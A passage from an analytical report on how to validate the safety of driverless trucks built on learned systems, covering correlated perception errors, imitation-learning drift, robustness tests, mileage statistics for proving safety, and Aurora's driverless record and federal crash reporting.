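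Some of the rest were serious. One system failed to detect a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. At the worst moment, avoiding it would have required decelerating at 2.4 m/s², slightly more than the maximum of 2.3 m/s² calculated earlier for a loaded truck on a wet road. Another system reported a vehicle that did not exist for 19 seconds. Braking for it would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s from a speed of only about 8 m/s. Both errors lasted for many frames in a row, which a per-frame miss rate does not show.

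Suppose a truck's perception system processes ten frames a second and misses a stopped car in 5% of them. At 65 mph on a dry road, with lidar that reaches 190 metres, the truck has about 2.4 seconds, or 24 frames, to detect the car in time to stop. If the misses were independent, like rolls of a die, the chance of missing the car in all 24 frames would be 0.05²⁴, which is effectively zero.

But the car looks almost the same from one frame to the next, so whatever caused one miss will probably cause another. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) represented this in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* with a chain that switches between two states, detected and missed. If a gap in detection lasts one second on average, each missed frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The chance of missing the car in all 24 frames is then 0.05 ×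 0.9²³, or 1 in 226. The table repeats the calculation for longer gaps, and for the 11.3 seconds that a lidar range of 450 metres would leave.

| How the 5% of misses occur | Chance of no detection in 2.4 s | Chance of no detection in 11.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |
| In gaps averaging 1 second | 1 in 226 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| In gaps averaging 10 seconds | 1 in 25 | 1 in 62 |
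| One car in 20 is never detected | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

All four systems would score 95% accuracy. The exact odds are illustrative, because real miss rates usually fall as the truck gets closer. Longer range helps a lot when the gaps are short, but it doesn't help at all when the network can't recognise the object.

A safety argument has to connect errors in single frames with the sequences of errors that cause crashes. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a separate formula for each hazardous pattern and each type of condition, since the connection can change with the conditions. Conditions can also affect how often sensors fail together. Three sensors that each miss an object 5% of the time will all miss it once in 8,000 times if their errors are independent, but much more often if heavy rain affects them all.

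### How imitation drifts

Every error by a learned driving policy changes where the truck goes, and therefore the situation the policy must handle next. A perception error has this effect only if the truck reacts to it. This feedback matters most for policies that learn by imitating recorded human drivers.

If the policy steers half a degree off course at 65 mph, the truck drifts sideways at 25 centimetres a second. A trailer 2.6 metres wide has 55 centimetres to spare on each side of a 3.7-metre lane, so it reaches the line in just over two seconds. Expert drivers rarely let this happen, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover. The policy's training data therefore hardly covers this situation, and the policy is more likely to make another error.

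The number of bad decisions on the road can grow with the square of the driving time. Let ε be the chance of an error at each decision in familiar situations, and T the number of decisions. A test on recorded driving will show εT errors on average, because the recording follows the human's path whatever the policy chooses. On the road, in the worst case, one error spoils every decision after it, and the expected number of bad decisions rises to about εT²/2. At one error per thousand decisions and ten decisions a second, ten seconds of recorded driving would show 0.1 errors on average, while ten seconds of real driving could produce five.

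Developers can reduce the drift by adding examples of recovery to the training data, or by training the policy in closed-loop simulation, where its mistakes affect the situations that follow. These methods cover only the deviations that the developer or the simulator generates. Mallak and Maalouf note in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) that improvements on recorded data often fail to make closed-loop driving safer.

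### What recent tests measured

Changes in a scene's appearance are the best understood problem and perhaps the most fixable. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to give 2,304 real driving scenes ten new looks each, such as heavy snow, dust or motion blur, while keeping the road layout almost unchanged. Three planners scored 5.8% to 10.1% lower on looks absent from training. When the researchers replaced the part that processes images with a large pretrained vision network and kept its weights fixed, the drops shrank to between 0.7% and 1.0%.

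In a further experiment, the researchers adjusted a smaller version of the pretrained network to the driving task. Its score on the standard test rose slightly, from 86.4 to 86.8, but its loss under changed appearance grew from 2.2% to 7.5%. A developer who chose between the two versions by their standard score would have picked the one more easily impaired by changes in appearance.

Mallak and Maalouf measured closed-loop driving in a simulator built from real recordings, changing up to three of five factors at a time. Moving from day to night cut performance by about 31%, and moderate rain cut it by about 7%. Some changes partly offset each other, while changes of season and time of day were especially harmful together, so separate tests at night and in winter would not predict performance on a winter night. Policies with pretrained vision features stayed above 85% success with three factors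 changed, while all the others fell below 50%. The most robust version took about 2.4 seconds to process an image, during which a truck at 65 mph travels 68 metres. A version with another pretrained network was nearly as robust and took about 40 milliseconds.

Changes in the situation itself reduced performance more. In *Fail2Drive*, the success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% across 100 pairs of routes. The four strongest models lost an average of 7.2% on a combined score when something familiar ahead merely looked different, but 53.6% when they needed a new behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road or following people on foot. In uncertain situations, the models mostly kept following the lane. A program with hand-written rules and exact data about the scene succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so the routes were solvable, though the program had been extended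 to handle them.

These were research models driving cars on short simulated routes, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results transfer to real roads. The percentages are weak evidence of how a commercial truck would perform. The method would transfer more easily, because a developer could report how much its own system's performance drops between paired scenarios. Results from different laboratories are currently hard to compare. Software that predicts how other road users will move also generally performs worse under distribution shift. *ControlledShifts* (2026) describes the same difficulty in comparing results for this software and proposes a common score.

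A network that could detect unfamiliar inputs could at least slow the truck down. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) provides a lidar dataset for testing this ability, made up of real road scenes with unexpected objects labelled. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results on this dataset for two general methods. The first, a deep ensemble, trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. When set to catch 95% of the points on unexpected objects, it also flagged 37% of the ordinary points. The second, which repeatedly switches off random parts of one network, flagged 80%. Both rates are too high for a truck to brake at every warning.

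Newer methods are better at detecting unknown objects. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) claims far fewer false alarms, including in forests, where older methods developed for cameras flagged tree trunks as unknown objects. However, some detectors learn from artificial examples of unknown objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for instance, trains its detector on street scenes with objects pasted in from unrelated photographs. Such a detector can still miss rare objects that don't resemble its training examples.

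Another approach lets the network adapt while it drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that adaptation improved closed-loop scores under heavy image noise for all five models tested, but on only ten simulated routes and with the best available settings for each model. In a separate comparison of individual scenarios, adaptation made the driving worse in some. Adaptation also complicates validation, because the network on the road is no longer exactly the one that passed the tests.

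### The sceptics' case and the human driver

The arguments of Koopman, Marcus and Cummings are strongest together. Nobody can write down what the network should do in every situation, or even list the situations. People cope because they can reason about things they have never seen. Cummings's example is a driver who sees a stop sign partly hidden by a branch and infers the rest. If a network can only match patterns, success in any number of known situations is weak evidence about the unknown ones. Cummings doubts that more data will solve the problem, since each new sensor or condition requires more examples.

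Recent results support only part of this. In *Fail2Drive*, three of the four strongest models handled partly covered stop signs just as well as clean ones, so that kind of example is out of date. The blocked road is better evidence for the sceptics, because PlanT 2.0 had the position of every obstacle and still had not learned the general principle that a vehicle must not drive into occupied space. Cummings and Koopman also draw moderate conclusions. Cummings opposes a ban and wants regulators to set operating limits, and Koopman wants developers to justify their training data and simulations to an independent agency.

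A common reply is that nobody can specify or inspect a human driver either. A licensing examiner watches a short drive, cannot look inside the candidate's brain, and has no complete definition of a pedestrian. Human errors are also correlated in time, since a driver who falls asleep for four seconds misses everything that happens until he wakes. The reply is right that a complete specification cannot be a condition for driving, because no human would meet it.

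The driving test for humans can be short because the examiner already knows a lot about people. Someone who steers around a construction site with cones will also steer around one without them, and does not want to die. The enormous record of human driving supports these assumptions, but they may all be false for a network, so the same test may not be enough. PlanT 2.0 succeeded on 85% of the ordinary routes but scored zero at a construction site when the cones were missing.

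Trucks running the same software also share its weaknesses, whereas human drivers' weaknesses vary, so an unfamiliar type of trailer could cause crashes in several states in the same week. Unlike with human drivers, engineers can replay a scene to the software thousands of times with small variations, and one correction can reach every truck. But a correction that involves retraining partly changes how the software drives, so the old evidence may not fully apply.

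The reply justifies judging a network by how it drives, without a complete specification, but human drivers' record is not evidence of how safe the network is. The developer has to build a record for its own system, which takes a great deal of driving because fatal crashes are so rare.

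## How many miles would prove it

Human-driven trucks are in a fatal crash about once every 63 million miles, by the NHTSA benchmark for 2024. Aurora's trucks had driven just over 500,000 driverless miles by late September 2026, so even if they were much more dangerous than human-driven trucks, they would probably not have had a fatal crash yet. Simple statistics can show how far a fleet must drive without a fatal crash before that record is evidence of safety.

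### The basic calculation

Statisticians usually model rare crashes as a Poisson process, in which crashes happen independently of each other at a constant average rate. If the rate is r per mile, the chance of exactly k crashes in n miles is

P(k) = e^(−rn) × (rn)^k / k!

For zero crashes, this simplifies to e^(−rn). A fleet that matches the benchmark of 1.58 per 100 million miles therefore has a 99.2% chance of driving 500,000 miles without a fatal crash. A fleet ten times as dangerous has a 92% chance, and one a hundred times as dangerous still has a 45% chance, so driving that far without a fatal crash does little to distinguish these fleets.

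Over a longer distance, a dangerous fleet is less likely to stay clean. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, a developer needs a distance over which a fleet with rate r would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the fleet has to drive roughly three times the average distance between crashes without having one. For trucks that is 190 million miles, or 200 million if the benchmark is rounded down to 1.5 crashes per 100 million miles. If human drivers' true rate on interstates is nearer 0.8, as estimated earlier, the distance is about 370 million miles.

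By the same formula, if a fleet drives 500,000 miles without a fatal crash, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that the fatal crash rate is below 600 per 100 million miles. That limit is about 380 times the benchmark.

The required mileage depends heavily on the chosen confidence level. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, point out that ISO 21448 contains this formula but does not require a particular confidence level, and that its example uses 67%. A truck fleet would need 70 million miles at 67% confidence and 290 million at 99%.

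"95% confidence" means that a fleet at the benchmark or worse would pass no more than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a fleet that passes has a 95% chance of being safer than human drivers. If 20 developers each tested a fleet slightly worse than the benchmark, about one would pass on average.

Good fleets would also often fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three fatal crashes in 190 million miles and would fail 95% of the time. A fleet twice as safe would fail 78% of the time, and one ten times as safe would fail 26% of the time. Many of those crashes would be other drivers' fault but would still count.

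A developer can plan for this by allowing some fatal crashes and driving further. Allowing one raises the required distance to 300 million miles, and allowing two raises it to 400 million. But the developer has to choose the number in advance. Suppose it plans for 190 million miles without a fatal crash, has one, and then decides to continue to 300 million. A fleet whose fatal crash rate equals the benchmark now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

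Sequential tests avoid this problem. They repeatedly compare how well two crash rates fit the record so far, and stop once one fits much better. For example, a developer could compare the benchmark rate with half that rate, accepting a 5% risk of passing a fleet that only matches the benchmark and a 20% risk of failing one that crashes half as often. The fleet could then pass after 350 million miles if it had no fatal crashes, and each fatal crash would add 88 million miles. The simple test requires fewer miles when there are no crashes, but in a sequential test a crash doesn't force the developer to start again.

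### From miles to trucks

Aurora says its trucks average more than 225,000 miles a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aurora’s Driverless Ambition Meets Wall Street Shrug* (2026). At that rate, the 200 trucks it wants by the end of 2026 would drive 45 million miles a year and take a little over four years to reach 190 million. The 30,000 trucks it wants by 2030 would reach that total in about ten days.

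The growth planned in between matters more. Aurora's chief financial officer expects the fleet to grow from 200 trucks to more than 1,000 in a single year, according to Cadena 3's *Aurora planea tener 30,000 camiones autónomos para 2030, según su CFO* (2026), which cites a TechCrunch interview. If the fleet grew steadily from 200 to 1,000 trucks during 2027, it would drive about 135 million miles that year, and its total would pass 190 million in the spring of 2028.

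These dates assume that every truck is as busy as Aurora claims. Aurora reported a driverless total of 250,000 miles in January (Aurora, 2026) and nearly 440,000 at the end of June (Aurora, 2026). Two trucks averaging 225,000 miles a year would cover that difference of about 190,000 miles in roughly five months. Aurora had more than two driverless trucks for at least part of the period, so the 225,000-mile average probably describes trucks in full use. If the 200 trucks drove half as much, the test would take more than eight years.

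Either way, developers can get the proof only after their trucks are hauling freight on a large scale, because a trial of 190 million driverless miles would itself be a large commercial operation. Other road users would share the risk without having agreed to it.

The trial is not necessarily reckless, though. Human drivers covering the same 190 million miles would also have about three fatal crashes, so the trial adds risk only if the trucks are worse. If 200 trucks were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would have a fatal crash every 51 days on average. Two fatal crashes in the first 20 million miles would already be strong evidence of a problem, because a fleet as safe as human drivers has only a 4% chance of having that many. Road miles can expose a very bad fleet long before they can prove that a fleet is good, which is a strong reason to increase the number of trucks in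 steps.

### Showing that the trucks are better

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving vehicles would have to travel to show that they were no worse than human drivers. Using the 2013 death rate for all American road vehicles, 1.09 per 100 million miles, they found that the vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Matching human drivers is the least demanding claim, and they also worked out the distance for more ambitious ones.

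Measuring the crash rate takes many more miles than bounding it. The random variation in a count of x crashes is about √x, so the relative error is about 1/√x. To measure the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, researchers need (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 crashes. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

To show that a fleet is better than human drivers, its rate has to be low enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. If h is the human rate and λ is the fleet's lower rate, their formula is

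n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

The 1.645 gives a fleet no better than human drivers at most a 5% chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives the better fleet an 80% chance. The denominator contains the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the improvement makes the distance more than four times as long. A 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles to show, and a 5% improvement takes 215 billion, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

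The table applies their formulas to the truck benchmarks. The times in brackets are for 200 trucks that each drive 225,000 miles a year.

| What the developer wants to show | Fatal crashes | Injury crashes | All police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with a clean record | 190 million miles (4.2 years) | 8.1 million (66 days) | 1.8 million (15 days) |
| The rate to within 20%, if it is near the benchmark | 6.1 billion (135 years) | 260 million (5.8 years) | 58 million (1.3 years) |
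| 20% better than human drivers | 7.8 billion (174 years) | 334 million (7.4 years) | 75 million (1.7 years) |

A fleet of 30,000 trucks could show a 20% improvement in fatal crashes in about 14 months, but it would be in about 99 fatal crashes during that time. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to show. If the trucks were twice as safe as human drivers, showing it would take 1.2 billion miles with no more than 12 fatal crashes, according to an exact Poisson calculation. Driving that far would take 200 trucks 27 years and 30,000 trucks a little over two months.

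These distances are optimistic because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock note that it changes from year to year and that police records miss many minor crashes. For trucks, NHTSA's rate has been as high as 1.77 since 2020. A fleet with a rate 20% below that would be only 10% below the 2024 rate, and showing a 10% improvement takes about 35 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before releasing their vehicles, and ten years later this is still true for fatal crashes. But Aurora plans to have 300 times as many vehicles as their hypothetical fleet, with each truck driving about as far as one of their cars, which covered 219,000 miles a year. If Aurora succeeds, its trucks will routinely cover the distances after release that Kalra and Paddock considered impossible to drive beforehand.

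### Counting events that happen more often

Counting a more common event than fatal crashes would reduce the miles needed. Driving 8.1 million miles without an injury crash would show that self-driving trucks have injury crashes no more often than human-driven trucks, and 200 trucks could cover that distance in about two months.

Injury crash rates are evidence about deaths only if injury crashes turn fatal as often as they do with human drivers. Human-driven trucks are in about 23 injury crashes for every fatal one. Suppose a driverless fleet had half as many injury crashes because it never tailgated or got distracted, but each was three times as likely to be fatal because the truck sometimes failed to recognise a stopped vehicle and hit it at full speed. Its fatal crash rate would be 50% above the human benchmark despite its lower injury crash rate. Even with human drivers, the ratio of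 injury crashes to fatal ones differs between heavy and medium trucks.

Crash counts are also more complete for driverless trucks than for human drivers. A driverless truck's sensors record every scrape, while Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported. Comparing the two counts directly would make driverless trucks look worse than they are.

Developers that use safety drivers can also count how often those drivers take over. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, modelled the trend in Waymo's takeovers over 51 months of testing. They found the resulting forecasts useful for planning tests but warned against treating takeovers as a measure of safety. A developer could reduce takeovers by discouraging its drivers from intervening, and drivers who come to trust the system may intervene less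 even when they should.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses are more common than any kind of crash, and a developer could use them to estimate how often crashes will occur. The method is extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict floods, which uses the most extreme values observed so far to estimate how often more extreme ones will occur. The developer would choose a measure of danger, such as the time left before a collision if neither vehicle changed speed or direction, and record the worst moments. It would then fit a curve to those times and extend the curve to zero, where the vehicles collide.

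Suppose a truck comes within two seconds of a collision once every 10,000 miles, and the time remaining falls short of two seconds by an amount that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 seconds. The chance that such a near miss becomes a collision is then e^(−2/0.2), or about 1 in 22,000, so the truck would collide about once every 220 million miles. The developer could make this estimate after a million miles, which would include about 100 near misses.

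But a small error in the curve becomes very large when the developer extends it that far. With 100 near misses, the mean is uncertain by about 20% in either direction. If the mean is 0.24 seconds, the truck would collide once every 42 million miles, and if it is 0.16 seconds, once every 2.7 billion. Those estimates differ by a factor of more than 60, even assuming the distribution has the right shape.

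Betschinske and colleagues report that this method, applied to recordings of everyday driving, has predicted collision rates that agreed with traffic statistics, using far fewer miles than counting crashes would need. They also report that the results depended strongly on the chosen measure of danger. A more serious problem for a learned system is that the method assumes collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. Near misses are good evidence about gaps and braking, because a truck that follows too closely will have many narrow escapes before it hits anything. They are weak evidence about failures to recognise an object, because a truck that fails to recognise one kind of trailer may have no narrow escapes until it meets that trailer in its own lane.

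### Starting with some confidence

Before the first driverless mile, a developer already has some evidence about its system from tests on tracks and in simulation. Bayesian statistics can take this evidence into account. The assessor expresses their initial beliefs about the crash rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it as the miles accumulate.

The difficulty is that the required mileage can depend largely on the prior. Someone who starts by considering every crash rate equally likely needs the same 190 million clean miles as before. Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also regard as neutral but which gives more weight to low rates. It reduces the requirement to 122 million miles without any new evidence about the trucks.

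Zhao and colleagues developed a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, for self-driving vehicles. The assessor only has to state a probability θ that the fleet already meets an ambitious target ε, such as being 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. After a clean record, the worst case is that the fleet either only just meets the target or is only just worse than the benchmark r. The confidence that it is no worse than the benchmark is then

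θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−rn))

Using RAND's death rate, Zhao and colleagues found that an assessor who was initially 90% sure would need 69 million clean miles for 95% confidence, compared with RAND's 275 million. One who was only 10% sure would need 476 million. With the truck benchmark, the distances are 48 million and 330 million. An assessor who started out 95% sure would need no miles, so the required distance depends heavily on the initial belief.

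A strong prior also makes a fatal crash count much more heavily against the fleet. Zhao and colleagues assume that no vehicle can do better than one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles. In the worst case, a fleet that meets the target might be that safe, so a single fatal crash would strongly suggest that the fleet misses the target. For trucks, one fatal crash would raise the distance required by someone who started out 90% confident from 48 million miles to about 1.1 billion, while the simple test would need only 300 million.

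Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a learned system's design correct, and suggest basing the initial confidence on simple safety components outside the network, such as one that stops the vehicle. That is reasonable, but someone still has to turn evidence about a component into a number such as 90%. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for this and, until one exists, recommend a prior that treats all rates equally. The Bayesian approach is therefore mostly a way to combine road miles with other evidence, and doesn't make that evidence any stronger.

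### Splitting the risk by cause

A developer can also break the risk into parts and test each part wherever testing is cheapest. For example, the rate per mile at which a truck fails to stop for a stationary vehicle in its lane is the number of such encounters per mile multiplied by the chance of failing to stop in each one.

Suppose the developer allows this cause one tenth of the benchmark, and trucks meet a stationary vehicle in their lane once every 20,000 miles. If every failure were fatal, the truck could fail in at most 1 of about 31,600 encounters. The developer has to split its 5% allowance for error between the encounter rate and the failure rate. With an equal split, it needs about 117,000 encounters without a failure. If only some failures would be fatal, the developer can allow proportionally more of them, provided it can estimate the fatal share.

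This saves no driving if all the encounters happen on the road, because 117,000 of them would take 2.3 billion miles. The saving comes from producing encounters on a test track, in simulation or from recordings, and depends on how closely they resemble real ones. A thousand tests with the same parked trailer would add little information about other trailers.

Redundancy appears to help even more. If a crash requires two independent systems to fail in the same encounter, each can be allowed to fail about once in 180 encounters, and about 660 encounters without a failure would be enough to test each system. But if a shared cause such as heavy rain makes both fail in one encounter in 1,000, they will fail together at least 30 times as often as the developer allowed. Testing each system alone would not show this.

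Causes that nobody has listed are the hardest to test for. If the developer reserves a tenth of the benchmark for them, it needs 1.9 billion clean miles to show that they stay below that limit, ten times the distance needed for the whole benchmark. Dividing up the risk works well for known hazards but makes the claim about unknown ones harder to prove on the road.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches of this general kind, including deliberately choosing difficult routes. They concluded that each has gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none can fully replace road testing. They consider extreme value theory and splitting failures by cause especially worth developing, partly because engineers can learn from both how the system fails.

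### When the miles do not add up

All these calculations assume that a mile driven last year is evidence about a mile driven next year. For driverless trucks, this assumption fails in several ways.

Software and hardware keep changing. Aurora (2026) said in its second-quarter results announcement that its second-generation trucks have new software as well as new hardware. Nearly 440,000 of its driverless miles predate those trucks, so they could have driven at most about 60,000 of the 500,000 miles reported in September. Without a fatal crash, 60,000 miles can show only that the fatal crash rate is below about 5,000 per 100 million miles. Aurora plans a third generation of hardware for late 2027, according to Cadena 3. Even if the fleet grew as planned, the second generation would not have reached 190 million miles by then.

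Restarting the mile count after every update would be too strict, since a new version usually shares most of its behaviour with the old one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant crash rate may be a fair approximation if simple safety components, which change less often, prevent most of the network's errors from causing harm. Developers can also replay recorded sensor data through new software, but Betschinske and colleagues note that new driving is still needed when the sensors change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide to structuring safety arguments, concludes that each version requires "some on-road testing". If Aurora had 200 trucks and counted only the miles since a quarterly update, it would have about 11 million, enough to show a rate no worse than 17 times the benchmark.

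The roads and weather in the test miles also have to be representative of those the trucks will face. Aurora said in February 2026 that bad weather had constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time over the previous year. Its early miles therefore came disproportionately from good weather, though it has since extended driverless operation to more rain, fog and wind. Suppose its trucks matched human drivers in fair weather but were ten times as dangerous in heavy rain. If heavy rain made up 10% of future driving, their overall rate would be 1.9 times the benchmark, and fair-weather miles could not reveal it. To bound the rate in heavy rain alone, the fleet would need 190 million miles in heavy rain, or 1.9 billion miles in total.

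Truck crashes kill one person outside a vehicle per 490 million truck miles, so driverless trucks would have to drive roughly 1.5 billion miles without such a death to show that they were no more dangerous to this group.

Crashes may not be independent either, because every truck runs the same software. A fleet of 1,000 trucks might drive 225 million miles a year and have fatal crashes only in a rare kind of dust storm, which arrives once every three years on average and causes 12 fatal crashes in a day. Its long-run average would be four fatal crashes a year, slightly worse than the benchmark. It would have a 72% chance of a year without a fatal crash, compared with less than 2% for a fleet with the same average and independent crashes. Its developer could therefore drive 225 million miles without a fatal crash and pass the test comfortably, still unaware that these storms cause crashes.

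### "Hundreds of billions of miles"

Some people in the industry think developers need far more driving than the formula suggests. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *The Biggest Gap in Driverless Trucking Isn’t Tech. It’s Safety Validation* (2026), Stefan Heck, the chief executive of Nauto, says driverless trucking needs much larger data sets: "We're talking hundreds of billions of miles." Nauto sells safety technology to truck fleets, so Heck has a commercial interest in how the industry collects its data.

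Two hundred billion miles is about 1,000 times more than is needed to show that self-driving trucks are as safe as human drivers. Driving that far without a fatal crash would show a fatal crash rate below 0.0015 per 100 million miles, a thousandth of the benchmark, and would take 30,000 trucks about 30 years. Of the cases in this section, only showing a very small improvement takes close to that many miles. Showing that the trucks are 5% better than human drivers, for example, takes about 150 billion.

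Heck was talking about rare situations, however, and his number makes more sense for those. If a situation arises once in a billion miles, a fleet has to drive 3 billion miles for a 95% chance of meeting it even once, and about 100 billion to collect 100 examples. Such situations matter if there are enough of them. Sixteen kinds, each arising once in a billion miles and always fatal, would by themselves put a fleet at the benchmark.

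Human drivers can cover some or all of those miles. Large trucks in the US already drive about 330 billion miles a year, and cameras on some of them could collect many examples for training and testing. But the recordings would show what happened around a human driver, so a developer would still have to find out how its own truck would have reacted.

Heck also compares driverless trucks with aircraft and nuclear reactors, which he says operate at "seven nines" of reliability, or 99.99999%. This number can't serve as a target without a unit. If it meant reliability per mile, it would allow ten failures per 100 million miles. If each failure were a fatal crash, the trucks would be six times as dangerous as the human drivers they replaced.

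## What driverless fleets have shown so far

### Half a million driverless truck miles

Almost all of the public record of driverless freight on American highways comes from Aurora, which reports its own mileage. Aurora had driven just over 1,200 miles without a driver when it announced its launch in May 2025. Its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) give later totals. Lockridge gives the June total, and Financial Express cites a company post for the October total.

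| Date | Driverless miles since launch, according to Aurora |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 1,200 |
| Early October 2025 | over 100,000 |
| January 2026 | over 250,000 |
| April 2026 | over 370,000 |
| End of June 2026 | nearly 440,000 |
| 8 October 2026 | over 500,000 |

Aurora's total has grown more slowly since the spring. It added roughly 45,000 miles a month between October and January. If its latest total is close to 500,000, it added only about 18,000 a month between July and early October. Aurora had deliberately cut the number of trucks in driverless service. Its figure of 225,000 miles a year per truck comes from the trucks it runs for a single carrier, Werner.

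By the end of April 2026, Aurora's trucks had covered more than 5.3 million commercial miles, but only about 7% of those miles were driverless, with the rest supervised. Kodiak's highway trucks still carried an observer in September, so their miles do not count as driverless.

Aurora also claims "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" over its driverless miles. This is a narrower claim than zero collisions, because it excludes any that Aurora itself attributes to someone else. Jacobs, in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*, left out this qualification and reported that the company "maintains a perfect safety record".

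Ordinary truck drivers could often make the same claim. At NHTSA's rate, human-driven trucks average 0.8 police-reported crashes of any kind per 500,000 miles. If other people caused half of those, a human fleet would have about a two-in-three chance of driving that far without causing one. Aurora's record is therefore encouraging evidence of the software's everyday competence, but it doesn't yet show whether the trucks cause more or fewer crashes than the drivers they replace.

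### Crashes of supervised trucks

The best-known crash of a self-driving truck happened on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, on 6 April 2022. A truck belonging to TuSimple, then a leading developer, turned sharply left across a lane and hit a concrete barrier, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*. The safety driver on board steered against the turn, and nobody was injured.

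TuSimple's report to NHTSA, quoted in Tank Transport's *Feds reviewing autonomous truck mishap*, states that the driver and a test engineer tried to engage the ADS before its computer had initialised. The truck then carried out an old command to turn left. According to an internal TuSimple account, which the Wall Street Journal obtained and Heavy Duty Trucking quotes, the command was two and a half minutes old and the system should have erased it. A truck travelling at 65 mph covers 2.7 miles in that time.

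According to CDLLife, TuSimple grounded its fleet and added automated checks to prevent what it called human error. The two people in the cab did make a mistake, but that is a poor explanation of the crash, because conventional software can compare a command's time stamp with the clock and refuse to carry out an old one. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a neural network misjudged the road, so even a perfect test of the learned parts would probably have missed the fault.

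The public learned of the crash only in June, when regulators disclosed it. The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) reported that the truck "slammed into a concrete barricade", while the company described a minor scrape. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, closed its investigation without a penalty, and TuSimple (2023) said that NHTSA had not opened an investigation. The absence of a penalty is weak evidence that the system was safe, because the driver's intervention had kept the damage small.

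Two other cases began with another driver's actions. In 2022, a semi moved into the lane of a supervised truck from Waymo Via, Waymo's former freight business, and forced it off the road. *Behind the scenes of Waymo's worst automated truck crash* reports that the operator went to hospital with injuries that Waymo called "moderate", and that the other truck drove away. Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe* describes a collision in which the ADS immediately detected the impact and the operator then took control, slowed down and pulled over.

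Aurora says the ADS would have done the same with nobody on board. That may be true, but the incident tested only detection, because a human did the rest. A driverless truck also has fewer ways to prevent such a collision. According to Financial Express, Aurora's trucks cannot sound their horns autonomously. A human who saw another truck drifting into the lane could honk.

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counted 1,493 crashes in NHTSA's data between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system (ADS) had been engaged shortly before the crash. Only 37 involved a heavy vehicle with an ADS. Most of those vehicles probably had a safety driver, because Aurora began its driverless service only at the end of the period. Calculating a crash rate from the 37 crashes would require knowing how far all the developers' trucks drove.

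### What the federal crash reports leave out

Wiacek's data come from crash reports required by an order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and has amended several times. Companies named in the order must report certain crashes if an ADS was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive.

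The trend in reported crashes is almost impossible to interpret without mileage. Reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, but robotaxi services were also expanding. Since June 2025, less severe ADS crashes have been reportable only if property damage exceeds a threshold, so reports could fall after that date without any improvement in the driving.

The reports also cover very different events. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report from Atlanta in which a Waymo car stopped for a heavy truck, the truck began reversing, and the car backed up briefly before stopping again. The truck kept reversing and hit the car. In a simple count, this collision has the same weight as one in which a robotaxi drives into a stationary car.

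The 30-second rule matters most for supervised vehicles. Wiacek found six rear-end crashes in which a light vehicle with a safety driver hit the vehicle ahead after the driver had deliberately disengaged the ADS, and none in which the ADS was still engaged. Counting only crashes with the ADS engaged at impact would leave out all six. The safety drivers may have caused these crashes, or they may have taken over too late to prevent crashes the system was about to cause.

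Outsiders can't always resolve such questions from the reports. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the system's version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the crash narrative. Engineers need these facts to tell whether a learned system's failure involved the current software and happened in conditions it was supposed to handle. NHTSA also warns that first reports can be incomplete or unverified.

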